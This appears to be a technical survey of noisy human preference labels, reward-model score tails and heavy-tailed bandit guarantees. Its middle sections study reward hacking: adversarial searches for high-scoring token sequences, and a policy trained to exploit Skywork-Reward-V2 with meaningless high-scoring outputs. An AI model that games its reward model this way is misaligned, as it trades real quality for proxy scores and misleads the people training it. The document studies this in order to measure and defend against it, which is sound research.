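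The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to assuming that people see the true reward gap between responses A and B plus a random error, and choose A if the total is positive. The error is drawn anew for each comparison from a logistic distribution, which is light-tailed because its tail shrinks like exp(−x). The model also assumes that the error has the same distribution for every pair, and violations of this assumption are much more harmful than departures from the logistic shape.

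Random label flips shrink the estimated preference gap. If 90% of people truly prefer A but 20% of all labels flip at random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the gap estimated with Bradley-Terry falls from 2.20 to 1.05. More labels don't correct this, because the observed share converges to 0.74. A still ranks higher, as it would with any random flip rate below 50%.

Label flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.60, but flipping 20% of labels reduces the inferred gap to 1.35, and no inferred gap can exceed 1.39. This can reverse comparisons of total reward even though every pair keeps its order. Suppose a new policy gains 4.60 on one prompt and loses 2.20 on each of two others. It is ahead by 0.20 in total, but the inferred rewards put it behind by about 0.74.

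Suppose the labels accurately record people's choices, but the hidden error has a Cauchy distribution with scale 1. This is Student's t with one degree of freedom, so its tail index is 1 and it has no mean. With a true gap of 5, people choose A with probability ½ + arctan(5)/π = 0.937, which corresponds to a gap of 2.70 under the Bradley-Terry model. A true gap of 50 would give an estimate of 5.05, and each further tenfold increase adds only about 2.3 to the estimate. The model overestimates small gaps by up to 27%.

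So an extremely heavy tail in the hidden utility distorts the scale but preserves the order. The order is preserved under any symmetric error that has some density around zero and the same distribution for every pair. The choices remain bounded, so with 1,000 comparisons the standard error of the 0.937 figure is below 0.01.

It takes at least three responses, not just a single pair, to tell which error distribution is right. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 93.7% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the gaps add up to 5.40, so A should beat C 99.6% of the time. Under the Cauchy model, they add up to 10, and A should beat C 96.8% of the time. Random flips also make the gap between A and C look too small, but they cap choice rates (at 80% in the example above), whereas Cauchy choice rates approach 100% as the gap grows.

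Flips that depend on content are different because they can reverse a ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer A to a long answer B, but 30% of those who prefer A choose B because it looks more thorough, and nobody who prefers B chooses A. A's share falls to 42%, and the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is −0.32 when the true gap is +0.41. If 60% of people prefer A, one-way flips by just 17% of them are enough to reverse the order. If 90% prefer A, it takes about 44%. Because this noise is systematic, more labels would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking.

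### Labels that contradict the reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, found many apparent errors in two datasets where people compare clips of a robot hand manipulating a pen. The human labels contradicted the reward that the benchmark's designers had written for the task in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other.

Random noise does not explain a contradiction rate above 50%, although they call it noise. People picking at random would contradict the reward half the time, and people who knew anything about it would contradict it less often. If the true rate were 60%, reversing every label would make the labels better predictions of the reward. Sampling error could explain part of the excess. With 100 labels, 60% would be two standard errors above chance and 55% only one.

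The other explanation is that people were judging something other than what the written reward measures. The reward for a short clip might favour a pen that is already near its target, while a viewer might favour the clip that shows more progress or a steadier grip. Researchers use human preferences because they often can't write down the right reward, so it is odd to treat the written reward as the truth whenever the two conflict. But if a benchmark scores policies by that reward, labels that conflict with it are misleading whatever the reason.

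Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two datasets, but these scores don't establish that the labels were informative. For the pen tasks, the method also imitates the recorded behaviour, so it could do fairly well even with useless labels. In a separate test on a simulated four-legged robot, all the methods did worse when the researchers flipped close to 50% of the labels at random. This shows that random flips are harmful, but not that the people judging the pen clips were flipping at random.

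A better test would have several people judge the same clips twice. Answers that contradicted the reward but were consistent across both people and sessions would show a different preference, while answers that changed from one session to the next would be noise.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences and learns one reward model per group. Pooling labels within a group averages out individual mistakes without merging different tastes. The algorithm can't detect a bias that everybody shares, because that looks exactly like a common preference.

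### Simulated raters

Because nobody knows the true utility behind real labels, researchers often test their methods on simulated raters with a known reward. The results depend on how these raters make mistakes.

The simplest simulated rater flips each label with the same fixed probability. Christiano and colleagues used 10% in their influential early work, according to Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. Metz and colleagues instead add noise to the underlying rewards before comparing clips, so labels flip mainly when the clips are similar in quality. For ratings from 1 to 10, they add normal noise, truncated to keep the ratings within the scale. Both designs rule out heavy tails.

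Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, used three kinds of rater to train simulated robots:

- The random rater follows Bradley-Terry with a temperature of 1, 2 or 3, so most errors are on close calls.
- The short-sighted rater gives the latest moments of a clip the most weight. In the most extreme version, each step counts 0.3 times as much as the one after it, so the last step alone has about 70% of the weight.
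- The mistaken rater gets the *clearest* comparisons wrong. Within each batch, it reverses the labels of the pairs with the largest differences in true reward.

The random rater fits the limited retest evidence best, since people seem to change their minds more often when the options are close. Only the short-sighted rater's errors come from a consistent way of judging, and it gives the same wrong answer every time. None of the three favors long or flattering answers, so a method that passes all these tests could still fail on the biases that researchers have measured.

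### A correction term for every label

Bukharin and colleagues used these raters to test R3M, a method that lets training partly discount labels that look wrong. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, the loss for a label is −log σ(g), where σ is the logistic function and g is the model's reward gap in favour of the response the rater chose. R3M gives each label its own correction δ, which is zero or positive, and uses

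−log σ(g + δ) + λδ.

The correction makes a surprising label less surprising, but it carries a penalty of λ per unit. The best value is δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0), where g is the model's gap. With λ = 0.8, a label gets a correction only if the gap is below −1.39, which means the model clearly prefers the other response. If the gap is −3, the correction is 1.61.

R3M limits how much one label can influence the reward model. This influence is measured by the slope of the loss, which R3M lowers from 0.95 to 0.8 for a gap of −3. Ordinary training already limits the slope to 1, so a single bad label has bounded influence under either method. λ also determines how surprising a label must be before R3M treats it as an outlier.

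The supporting theorem covers a finite set of prompts and responses. It bounds the squared error of the learned rewards by a constant times (s + m)/n, where n is the number of labels, s the number of corrupted labels and m the number of prompt-response combinations. As n grows, the bound shrinks to zero only if the corrupted share of labels does too. This happens if s grows like √n, with 100 bad labels in 10,000 and 1,000 in a million, but not if a fixed 5% of labels are bad.

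The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R3M to ordinary training, so the case for R3M has to rest on its experiments. In the theorem, the penalty is 1/n per unit of δ, but raising δ by one unit lowers the average loss by less than 1/n. Every δ is therefore zero, and the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

The results are mostly favourable. The table shows those for the mistaken rater, as a fraction of the return a robot achieves when trained on the true reward. Each cell lists ordinary training first and R3M second.

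| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in all but one cell of the table, though results varied a lot across the ten runs in each average. Training still fails with R3M when a quarter of the labels are wrong and the errors are on the clearest comparisons. Gains were often larger with the random rater. At a temperature of 2, R3M raised the return from 0.67 to 0.85 on Ant and from 0.41 to 0.65 on Hopper.

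Bukharin and colleagues also applied R3M to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used human labels for dialogue and summaries, and had another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judge the results on 800 prompts per task. With R3M, the win rate against the starting model rose from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. Each gain is a little under two standard errors if the evaluations are independent. For summaries, filtering the data did slightly better (62.6%) but required twice as much training. A language model is also an imperfect judge of whether training has removed human bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, some language models favoured long answers by about 10 percentage points more than people did.

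R3M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, which the researchers take as a sign that the summary labels are noisier. In *RLTHF* (2025), the dialogue labels looked noisier. A reward model trained on all the human labels in the same two collections contradicted 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. Reversing the contradicted labels before training raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% for dialogue, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% for summaries. Neither method measures the true error rate, since both count labels that fit a trained model poorly, and they use different cutoffs.

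This is also why R3M can't be expected to fix a common bias. In the example of the short and long answers, 58% of the votes go to the long one. A model trained on many such pairs learns to score longer answers higher, and the honest votes for short answers then look like outliers.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops the sparsity assumption and trains a network to predict, from the content of a pair, how likely its label is to have flipped. This fits the measured biases better, but the labels alone can't distinguish a real preference from frequent errors. If people often choose long answers, they may prefer length, or their labels may often flip towards the longer answer. The paper assumes that Bradley-Terry describes people's real intentions and that errors usually come from outside, for example from distraction or tampering, whereas *compar:IA* attributes many of the known biases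 to human judgement itself. Separating preferences from errors requires evidence beyond the labels, such as the length-reversed pairs in *JudgmentBench* or the safety scores for clinical answers.

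## Measured tails of learned reward models

Human labels are bounded, but Bradley-Terry training on them doesn't cap a reward model's scores. A strange response could in principle score 500 when ordinary ones score between −5 and 5. Researchers who have measured the scores of ordinary text have mostly found light upper tails. There is much less evidence about unusual text, which optimisers tend to find.

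### The first measurement

Kwa and colleagues made the first measurement in 2024, on two open reward models: a small one based on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha.

| Reward model | Text it scored | Number of texts | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-based | random tokens, length 1,024 | 30,000 | close to normal |
| Starling | random tokens, length 1,024 | 30,000 | slight right skew, ambiguous upper tail |
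| Starling | chat model's responses, up to 133 tokens | 16,000 | left skew, otherwise close to normal |

The random texts are gibberish. Llama 2 7B-chat generated the responses in the last row by continuing from five random tokens. Their scores bent downward on a quantile plot against the exponential distribution, which is consistent with a tail lighter than exponential. The Hill plot never levelled off, so it showed no sign of a power law.

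Starling's scores for random text are harder to interpret. The exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 for the highest scores but fluctuated for lower ones. The 0.20 is presumably the reciprocal of the tail index, which would then be about 5. That is close to the 5.5 that the Hill estimator gives for the top 1% of an exponential sample. Kwa and colleagues call this result consistent with a light tail, which seems fair.

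The Hill estimate for a reward model also depends on an arbitrary zero point, because the estimator uses ratios of scores and Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between them. In the earlier example with a threshold of 10 and values of 12, 15, 20 and 40, the estimated index was 1.5. Adding 10 to the threshold and every value raises the estimate to 2.4 without changing any preference prediction.

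Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's responses averaged about −0.33. But the chat model would produce this sequence with a probability of only about e^(−1340). Suppose a policy uses the sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the chat model is about

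0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The average score rises by 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. (The paper prints the difference as 2.2377 − 0.3329, which would give 0.019, but its stated gain of 0.0257 is right if the average was −0.3329. A minus sign probably got lost.)

Both gains are tiny. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could return only responses from the top 1 in 630,000, which would raise the average score by nearly five standard deviations if scores were normal. Using the sequence less often doesn't help, because the gain shrinks along with the number of nats. A sequence this improbable would have to score more than 1,300 to gain one point per nat.

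A single very high score at a moderate log-probability would have been an alarming sign of a heavy tail, but failing to find one is weaker evidence against one. The search covered a minute fraction of the possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues say that stronger optimisation methods might find more high-scoring ones.

### Newer reward models

Work on current reward models has found similar results, although most of it measures tails for another purpose. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) wanted to predict the best score in a large sample from a small one in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They took partial answers to competition mathematics problems, had a small Llama model complete them, and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2. They collected 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers. The bulk of the scores was skewed, but the top 20% closely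 matched the upper part of a normal distribution, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999 on a quantile plot.

Quantile plots of sorted data are always fairly straight, so an R² that high is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems. An exact exponential tail would give about 0.98 on the same plot. The fits are still better than that, which is some evidence against an exponential tail and stronger evidence against a heavy one. Plots for nine more partial answers looked similar, but all of them came from the same small model on the same kind of problem.

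*BEACON* (2025), which proposes a rule for when to stop sampling responses, reports that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normally distributed. Scores for some questions were skewed, including one with a few very low outliers. Low outliers distort estimates of the mean and variance, but an optimiser can't exploit them.

The largest collection of scores is in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026). They applied six highly ranked reward models to 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. For one subset, mathematics answers by Pythia 12B, they fitted the three possible limit distributions for the maximum of a large sample and concluded that such distributions model the scores reasonably well. This doesn't settle how heavy the tail is, because the three distributions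 together cover power laws, bounded tails and most of what lies in between.

Tails may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) presents a selection method that estimates a tail index for each prompt with the Hill estimator and chooses more cautiously where the tail looks heavy. Measuring each prompt separately avoids pooling scores with different spreads, which can make the tail look heavier than it is for any one prompt. But separate measurement leaves few extreme scores for each estimate. With the top 10 scores, the standard deviation of the estimator's mean log-ratio is about 32% of its true value, even if the tail is an exact power law.

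### Scores under optimisation pressure

Zhang and colleagues provide the main evidence of heavier tails. Their introduction cites Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed reward-model scores, although Kwa and colleagues mostly found light tails. Later, Zhang and colleagues describe open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and their plots of scores from a small reward model fit that description.

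A policy was trained to exploit Skywork-Reward-V2 with outputs that aren't meaningful language but still get abnormally high scores. Under a KL penalty, the policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, its score on Skywork-Reward-V2 kept rising, while its score on a second reward model rose and then fell. A different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, reduced both effects.

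Zhang and colleagues plotted the average of exp(sU) for the observed scores U and found that it grew faster with s than it would for a standard normal variable. This shows a departure from normality but not a heavy tail, because a bounded reward can produce the same result. For example, if a policy scores 10 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, and its scores are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, the average at s = 1 is about 210, compared with 1.65 for the normal. A policy that has partly learned an exploit could easily produce a small cluster of very high scores like this.

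Li and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which makes the two results useful to compare. The model's scores had a normal-looking upper tail on attempts at mathematics problems and a heavier one on the outputs of a policy trained to exploit it. The tail therefore depends on both the reward model and how the responses are generated.

The right way to generate the scored responses depends on the question. The theorems on KL penalties concern the tail of the reward under the starting policy. Scores from a policy that has already learned an exploit don't show that tail, because training may have made extremely rare responses common. Those scores do matter for training itself, since each update uses rewards from the current policy, and a few enormous ones can dominate it. Random tokens correspond to neither case, which is why Kwa and colleagues give more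 weight to the chat model's responses than to Starling's ambiguous scores on random tokens.

Sampling from the starting policy is the right approach in principle, but practical samples are too small to include the rarest responses that can matter. A policy with a KL divergence of only 1 nat from the starting policy can produce a kind of response 1% of the time that the starting policy would produce with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. A sample of 16,000 responses from the starting policy would almost certainly contain none of these. If they scored a few hundred points above average, the new policy's average score would rise by several points, but the histogram of sampled scores would look the same.

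### From light scores to light errors

All these studies measure the proxy reward U, but the danger comes from its error X. If X is independent of the true utility V, a light upper tail in U implies a light upper tail in X, because a huge positive error would usually produce a huge score. Kwa and colleagues therefore take light-tailed scores as a strong indication of light-tailed error. They note that heavy tails in X and V could cancel, but they don't expect this in practice.

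Heavy-tailed errors may not be unusual, even when a reward model's scores are bounded. For example, a model might score every medical answer between −5 and 5, while a few answers do enormous harm and give true utility a heavy lower tail. An answer with a utility of −1,000 and a score of 3 has an error of 1,003, so the errors have a heavy upper tail. Optimising the score does not particularly favour this answer, since a score of 3 is unremarkable, but the average score becomes a poor estimate of the average utility.

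Reward model errors can also do damage when every tail is light. Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had higher average scores than incorrect ones, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This systematic noise can give incorrect answers the highest scores in a large sample.

### The scale of the scores

For some experiments, Zhang and colleagues made heavy-tailed rewards from light-tailed ones by raising the absolute value of each score to a power, as high as 10, and keeping its sign. This never changes which of two responses scores higher, but with a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 4 becomes 65,536. If the original scores are sub-Gaussian, the new ones at that power are sub-Weibull with θ = 2/8 = 0.25, which allows a very heavy tail.

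Whether the tail matters therefore depends on how an algorithm uses the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-N depends only on the scores' ranks, so it returns the same response before and after the transformation. Training with a KL penalty uses the scores' values, so the transformation can change its result completely.

For moderate gaps, Bradley-Terry scores have a natural scale, because a gap of 2.20 means that people choose the better response 90% of the time. But a gap of 10 corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, which are too extreme to check with any ordinary preference dataset, so the scale in the tail is mostly the network's extrapolation.

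Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Zhou used a classifier, rather than a reward model, to measure the toxicity of text from four language models, then estimated the shape parameter ξ. This parameter is 1/a for a power law with tail index a, zero for an exponential or normal tail, and negative for many bounded distributions. Unlike the Hill estimate, this estimate doesn't change if every score shifts by the same constant.

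When Zhou used the classifier's probabilities, the estimates of ξ for the top 5% of texts were between 0.91 and 1.21. Taken literally, they imply a tail index of about 1, which is heavy enough that the mean might be infinite, even though a probability can't exceed 1. When Zhou converted each probability p to its logit, log(p/(1−p)), the estimates for the top 1% fell to between −0.18 and 0.

The heavy-tailed readings more likely come from converting logits to probabilities than from the ceiling at 1, which is Zhou's explanation. A small probability is almost exactly the exponential of its logit, and taking exponentials can turn a light tail into a heavy one, as it turns a normal variable into a lognormal. A ceiling alone should make a tail look lighter, and Zhou's analysis shows that scores piling up against it push ξ towards −1.

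### What a decisive measurement would need

A convincing study would sample from the policy that training starts with, analyse each prompt separately, and use the scores on the scale that the optimiser receives. It would also need many extreme values. In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts, of which 100 exceeded the threshold, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. The pilot had passed a goodness-of-fit test, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

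The standard error of ξ is roughly (1+ξ)/√n for n values above the threshold. With 10,000 responses to a prompt, the top 5% provide 500 values and a standard error of about 0.045 when ξ is near zero. An estimate of zero would be strong evidence against a power law with an index below about 11. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two reward models requires at least 1,570 such values from each.

The estimate should also be stable across thresholds. Zhou compared pairs of language models at five thresholds, and one pair appeared to differ at only one of them, so reporting that threshold alone would have produced a false positive. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric tail model nor tested its stability across thresholds, which makes their 2024 measurement incomplete by this standard. Zhou still considers their conclusion consistent with the toxicity results on the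 logit scale.

Even a precise estimate of ξ = 0 would not prove that the tail is light. The lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull distributions have ξ = 0 in the limit, and the theorems on KL penalties apply to any tail heavier than exponential. A more direct check is to plot −log P(U > x) against x. The plot is straight for an exponential tail, keeps getting steeper for a normal tail, and flattens out for a heavy tail.

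Gui and colleagues recommend making this plot for incorrect responses only, which also helps to separate error from quality. If utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, all incorrect answers to a problem have the same utility, so any variation in their scores is error. Yano and colleagues' scores would suit this test, since they cover 10,000 responses per problem, each known to be correct or incorrect.

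The plot still ends at the highest score in the sample. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of responses can guarantee how a larger one will behave, because a rare heavy-tailed component may not change the observed curve. Sampling therefore has to be combined with searches for high-scoring responses. These searches need to report how probable each response is under the starting policy, and they need to be repeated as search methods improve. They can show that a reward model has dangerous, reachable outliers, but not that it has none.

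## Why heavy tails break the standard bandit guarantees

The guarantees for standard bandit algorithms depend on whether the rewards have a light or heavy tail, which is often impossible to tell from a sample. The best-known of these algorithms is upper confidence bound (UCB). In every round, it adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's average reward so far and plays the action with the highest total. The margin is large for actions with few plays, so UCB keeps returning to an action until the evidence against it is strong.

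### From sub-Gaussian noise to logarithmic regret

The margin comes from the Chernoff bound. Suppose UCB has seen s independent rewards from an action with mean μ and sub-Gaussian noise of parameter σ. The chance that their average exceeds μ by more than r is then at most exp(−λsr + sλ²σ²/2) for any λ > 0. Choosing λ = r/σ² gives the limit stated earlier, exp(−sr²/(2σ²)). If we set this equal to a failure probability δ and solve for r, we get the confidence radius

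r = σ√(2 log(1/δ)/s).

Under this formula, the radius grows slowly as the required confidence rises. Lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies the radius by only √2, or about 1.4.

UCB uses this radius as its margin. The failure probability has to shrink over time, because every round brings another chance of a mistake. A common choice is δ = t⁻⁴ in round t, which gives a margin of σ√(8 log t/s).

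Suppose that in round t UCB plays an action whose mean is Δ below that of the best action. Then at least one of these statements is true:

- The best action's average plus its margin is below its true mean.
- The played action's average exceeds its true mean by more than its margin.
- The played action's margin is still larger than Δ/2.

If all three were false, the best action's total would be above its true mean. The played action's total would be at most its own mean plus two margins, which is no more than the best action's mean. UCB would then have played the best action instead.

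UCB may have played an action any number of times up to t, so the chance that the action's average is misleading in round t is at most t × t⁻⁴ = t⁻³. Over all rounds and both actions, misleading averages add fewer than three plays of the worse action in expectation. The margin falls to Δ/2 once the worse action has had 32σ² log n/Δ² plays, where n is the total number of rounds. Each of these plays adds Δ to the regret, so the regret from this action is at most about 32σ² log n/Δ.

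With σ = 1, a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, that is 1,768 plays and a regret of about 884. Every tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds only 147. (The proof in *Bandits with heavy tail* takes the same steps, but its printed constants are too small. Its margin allows a failure probability of t⁻² per average, while the proof counts t⁻⁴. The regret is still logarithmic.)

### Where the argument fails

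The derivation of the standard guarantees needs a finite moment generating function, which heavy-tailed rewards don't have. A heavy tail on either side removes the bound on sample means that deviate in that direction. Averaging more rewards doesn't help, because the sample mean has finite exponential moments only if the individual rewards do (Catoni, 2010, *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*). If the tails are heavier than sub-Gaussian but not heavy, the moment generating function is finite for small λ, and a modified UCB with a wider margin still has logarithmic regret.

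When the variance is finite, we can still use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the chance of an error above r to σ²/(sr²). This gives a radius of σ/√(sδ). The table compares the two radii for 1,000 rewards with variance 1, allowing for errors in both directions.

| Failure probability | Sub-Gaussian radius | Radius from variance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.086 | 0.14 |
| One in a thousand | 0.12 | 1.0 |
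| One in a million | 0.17 | 31.6 |

Both radii shrink at the same rate as data come in, but *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) describes the dependence on δ as exponentially worse when only the variance is known. Shrinking the radius from 31.6 to 0.17 would take about 34 million rewards instead of 1,000.

Catoni showed that Chebyshev's bound is nearly tight for the sample mean in the worst case, so a better proof would not help much. Consider a reward that is almost always 0 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of being about 31,600 or −31,600. Its variance is 1. A sample of 1,000 rewards has a one-in-a-million chance of including an extreme value, and one such value moves the average by 31.6.

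That example is tailored to the sample size and the failure probability. If the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows, the average eventually behaves like a normal variable, by the central limit theorem. Catoni gives a tighter bound for rewards with limited kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. If the kurtosis is at most 6, the value for a Laplace distribution, the radius in the last row of the table falls from 31.6 to about 0.48. This bound does not cover a power law with an index of 4 or less, because its kurtosis is infinite.

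The central limit theorem isn't enough for UCB, because UCB requires very high confidence from small samples. In Catoni's kurtosis bound, the error in the mean of s samples behaves like a normal error only down to failure probabilities of about 1/s. In round one million, UCB requires a failure probability of 10⁻²⁴ for an action it may have played fewer than 2,000 times.

Infinite variance makes the problem even worse. If a reward X with mean μ has an average |X − μ|^1.5 of at most 1, the sample-mean bound in *Bandits with heavy tail* gives a confidence radius of about 2,080 for 1,000 rewards and a one-in-a-million failure probability. The paper shows that this bound is also tight up to a constant factor.

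Using the wider radius in UCB doesn't work. With δ = t⁻⁴, the radius becomes σt²/√s, which grows over time even for an action that UCB plays in every round. The radii become much larger than the average rewards, so UCB always picks the action with the fewest plays. With two actions and a gap of 0.5, it loses 250,000 in expected reward over a million rounds. Keeping the narrower radius avoids this loss, but then the guarantee no longer holds. When the variance has a known bound, other estimators of the mean restore a radius close to the sub-Gaussian one.

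### One low draw and one high draw

Suppose action A's reward averages 1 and action B's is always 0.5. UCB assumes σ = 1 and starts by playing each action once. If A's first reward is very low, UCB switches to B and returns to A only when the margin it adds to A's average has grown enough to make up the difference. After a single play, that margin is √(8 log t), which grows extremely slowly. A first reward of −9.5 stops UCB from playing A again until about round 270,000, and a first reward of −10.5 stops it until about round 3.7 million. During this time, UCB gets no new rewards from A that could correct the average.

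With normal noise of variance 1, the chance of a first reward low enough to exclude A for a million rounds is about 10⁻²⁸. If the noise instead follows Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same variance, the chance is about 1.6 in 10,000, which adds about 79 to the expected regret. For a billion rounds, A's first reward has to be a little lower, and the chance falls to about 0.9 in 10,000. But the loss when this happens is much larger, so it adds about 44,000 to the expected regret, compared with a sub-Gaussian guarantee of about 1,300.

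A high draw from a bad action does more limited damage. Suppose B's rewards are noisy and an early play returns 1,000. UCB then keeps playing B until ordinary rewards have diluted that draw in B's average, which takes about 2,000 plays if we ignore the margins. Each play loses 0.5 in expected reward, so the regret is about 1,000, the size of the draw. The error corrects itself because UCB keeps collecting data on B, whereas after a low draw from the best action, UCB stops collecting the data that would correct the error.

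### Logarithmic regret and unknown tails

Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit algorithms*, proved that an algorithm cannot both be robust without assumptions about σ or the tail and have logarithmic regret. They call an algorithm consistent over a class of reward distributions if, for every problem in the class, its regret grows more slowly than any power of n. Their theorem covers four classes: all bounded rewards, all sub-Gaussian rewards, all light-tailed rewards, and all rewards with a finite moment of order 1+ε for some ε > 0. If an algorithm is consistent over any of these classes, its regret on every problem in that class eventually exceeds every multiple of log n.

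The standard guarantees fail because an algorithm that rarely plays a seemingly bad action can miss the rare, large rewards that make it the best one. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 0.5, and an algorithm plays B about 1,768 times in a million rounds, as the UCB guarantee allows. Now give B a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of 1,000 instead of 0.5. B's mean reward rises to about 1.5, which makes it the better action. But there is a 17% chance that 1,768 plays of B never produce the large reward. The algorithm then receives the same rewards as before, so it keeps playing A and its regret is about 500,000. The expected regret is therefore at least about 85,000.

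Logarithmic regret limits the algorithm to C log n plays of B, for some constant C. If each play hits the jackpot with small probability γ, the chance of missing it every time is about n^(−Cγ). The expected regret therefore grows at least like n^(1−Cγ). For any C, we can choose γ small enough to make this nearly linear, and the jackpot large enough to keep B the better action.

Ashutosh and colleagues make this argument using KL divergence. An earlier theorem shows that a consistent algorithm must play a bad action at least about (log n)/d times in n rounds, where d is the smallest KL divergence between the action's reward distribution and any distribution in the class that would make it the best action. Adding a large reward with probability γ gives a divergence of −log(1−γ), regardless of the reward's size. If the class doesn't limit the size of rewards, an arbitrarily small γ can make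 the action the best, so d is zero and the required number of plays grows faster than any multiple of log n.

The conflict comes from not knowing the scale of the rewards. It doesn't require heavy tails, since the jackpot in this example is bounded. Heavy tails make the conflict worse in practice, because limits on rare, huge rewards are especially hard to estimate from data.

Ashutosh and colleagues also show that a robust algorithm can have regret that grows only slightly faster than logarithmically. For light-tailed rewards, they replace the constant in UCB's margin with a slowly growing function f(t), giving √(f(t) log t/s). If the rewards are sub-Gaussian, the regret is then at most about 4f(t) log t/Δ, whatever σ is. For heavy-tailed rewards, a second version also ignores rewards larger than f(t) in absolute value.

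These guarantees hold only after a waiting period that depends on the unknown tail. In the proof for light tails, f(t) has to exceed 8σ². With f(t) = log t, this takes about 3,000 rounds if σ = 1 and about 2 × 10³¹ rounds if σ = 3. Using f(t) = (log t)² shortens the wait for σ = 3 to about 4,800 rounds, but it also raises the regret bound, from about 1,500 to about 21,000 for a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds.

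In simulations with two normally distributed actions, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, regret was well below these bounds, and the slower-growing of two functions did better even over short periods. In another test, where the larger standard deviation was 10, Ashutosh and colleagues built a rough guess of σ = 8 into the margin by using f(t) = 512 + log t. This gave lower regret than log t alone, and the algorithm would have remained consistent even if the guess had been badly wrong.

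All of these guarantees apply to a fixed problem as the number of rounds, n, grows. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) also considers the worst problem for each n. With a known bound on the second moment, an algorithm can keep worst-case regret to roughly order √n. Without one, it has to trade regret on fixed problems against worst-case regret. In the finite-variance case, the growth rate of regret on fixed problems times the square of the worst-case rate must be at least of order n². Nearly logarithmic regret on fixed problems therefore forces almost linear regret in the worst case.

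The balanced choice is n^(2/3) for both, which is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √n. Genalti and Metelli describe an algorithm that achieves this balance up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that if ε is unknown too, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret uniformly over all ε between 0 and 1.

### The distribution of regret

Regret as defined so far is an average over many possible runs, but a user normally gets only one. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) studies how regret varies between runs for "optimized" algorithms, which achieve the lowest possible expected regret, including the constant in front of log n. For two actions with normal rewards of variance 1, this minimum is about 2 log n/Δ. With a gap Δ of 0.5 and a million rounds, it is about 55, and regret in typical runs varies around that value with a standard deviation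 of about 21.

A few runs have far more regret than the rest. For normal rewards and many other continuous distributions, Fan and Glynn prove that the chance of regret above x is roughly 1/x, for x from any small power of n up to a fixed fraction of n. This is the tail of a Cauchy distribution, truncated because regret can't exceed n times the largest gap. The result fixes only the exponent, so the probability may differ from 1/x by logarithmic factors. No algorithm with logarithmic expected regret can have a heavier tail than this at the top of the range, because if regret of order n were much more likely than log n/n, those runs alone would push the average above log n.

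The proof uses a change of measure: it calculates the probability of a bad event in the real problem by comparing it with a problem in which that event is typical. Suppose the first action has mean 1 and the second has mean 0.5. In the comparison problem, the first action's mean is instead some value m below 0.5. An optimized algorithm then plays the first action only about 2 log n/(0.5 − m)² times and spends nearly all other rounds on the second.

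The same thing happens in the real problem if the first action's early rewards happen to look as if their mean were m. The chance of this is roughly exp(−s(1 − m)²/2) for s plays. Substituting the number of plays gives

n^(−((1 − m)/(0.5 − m))²).

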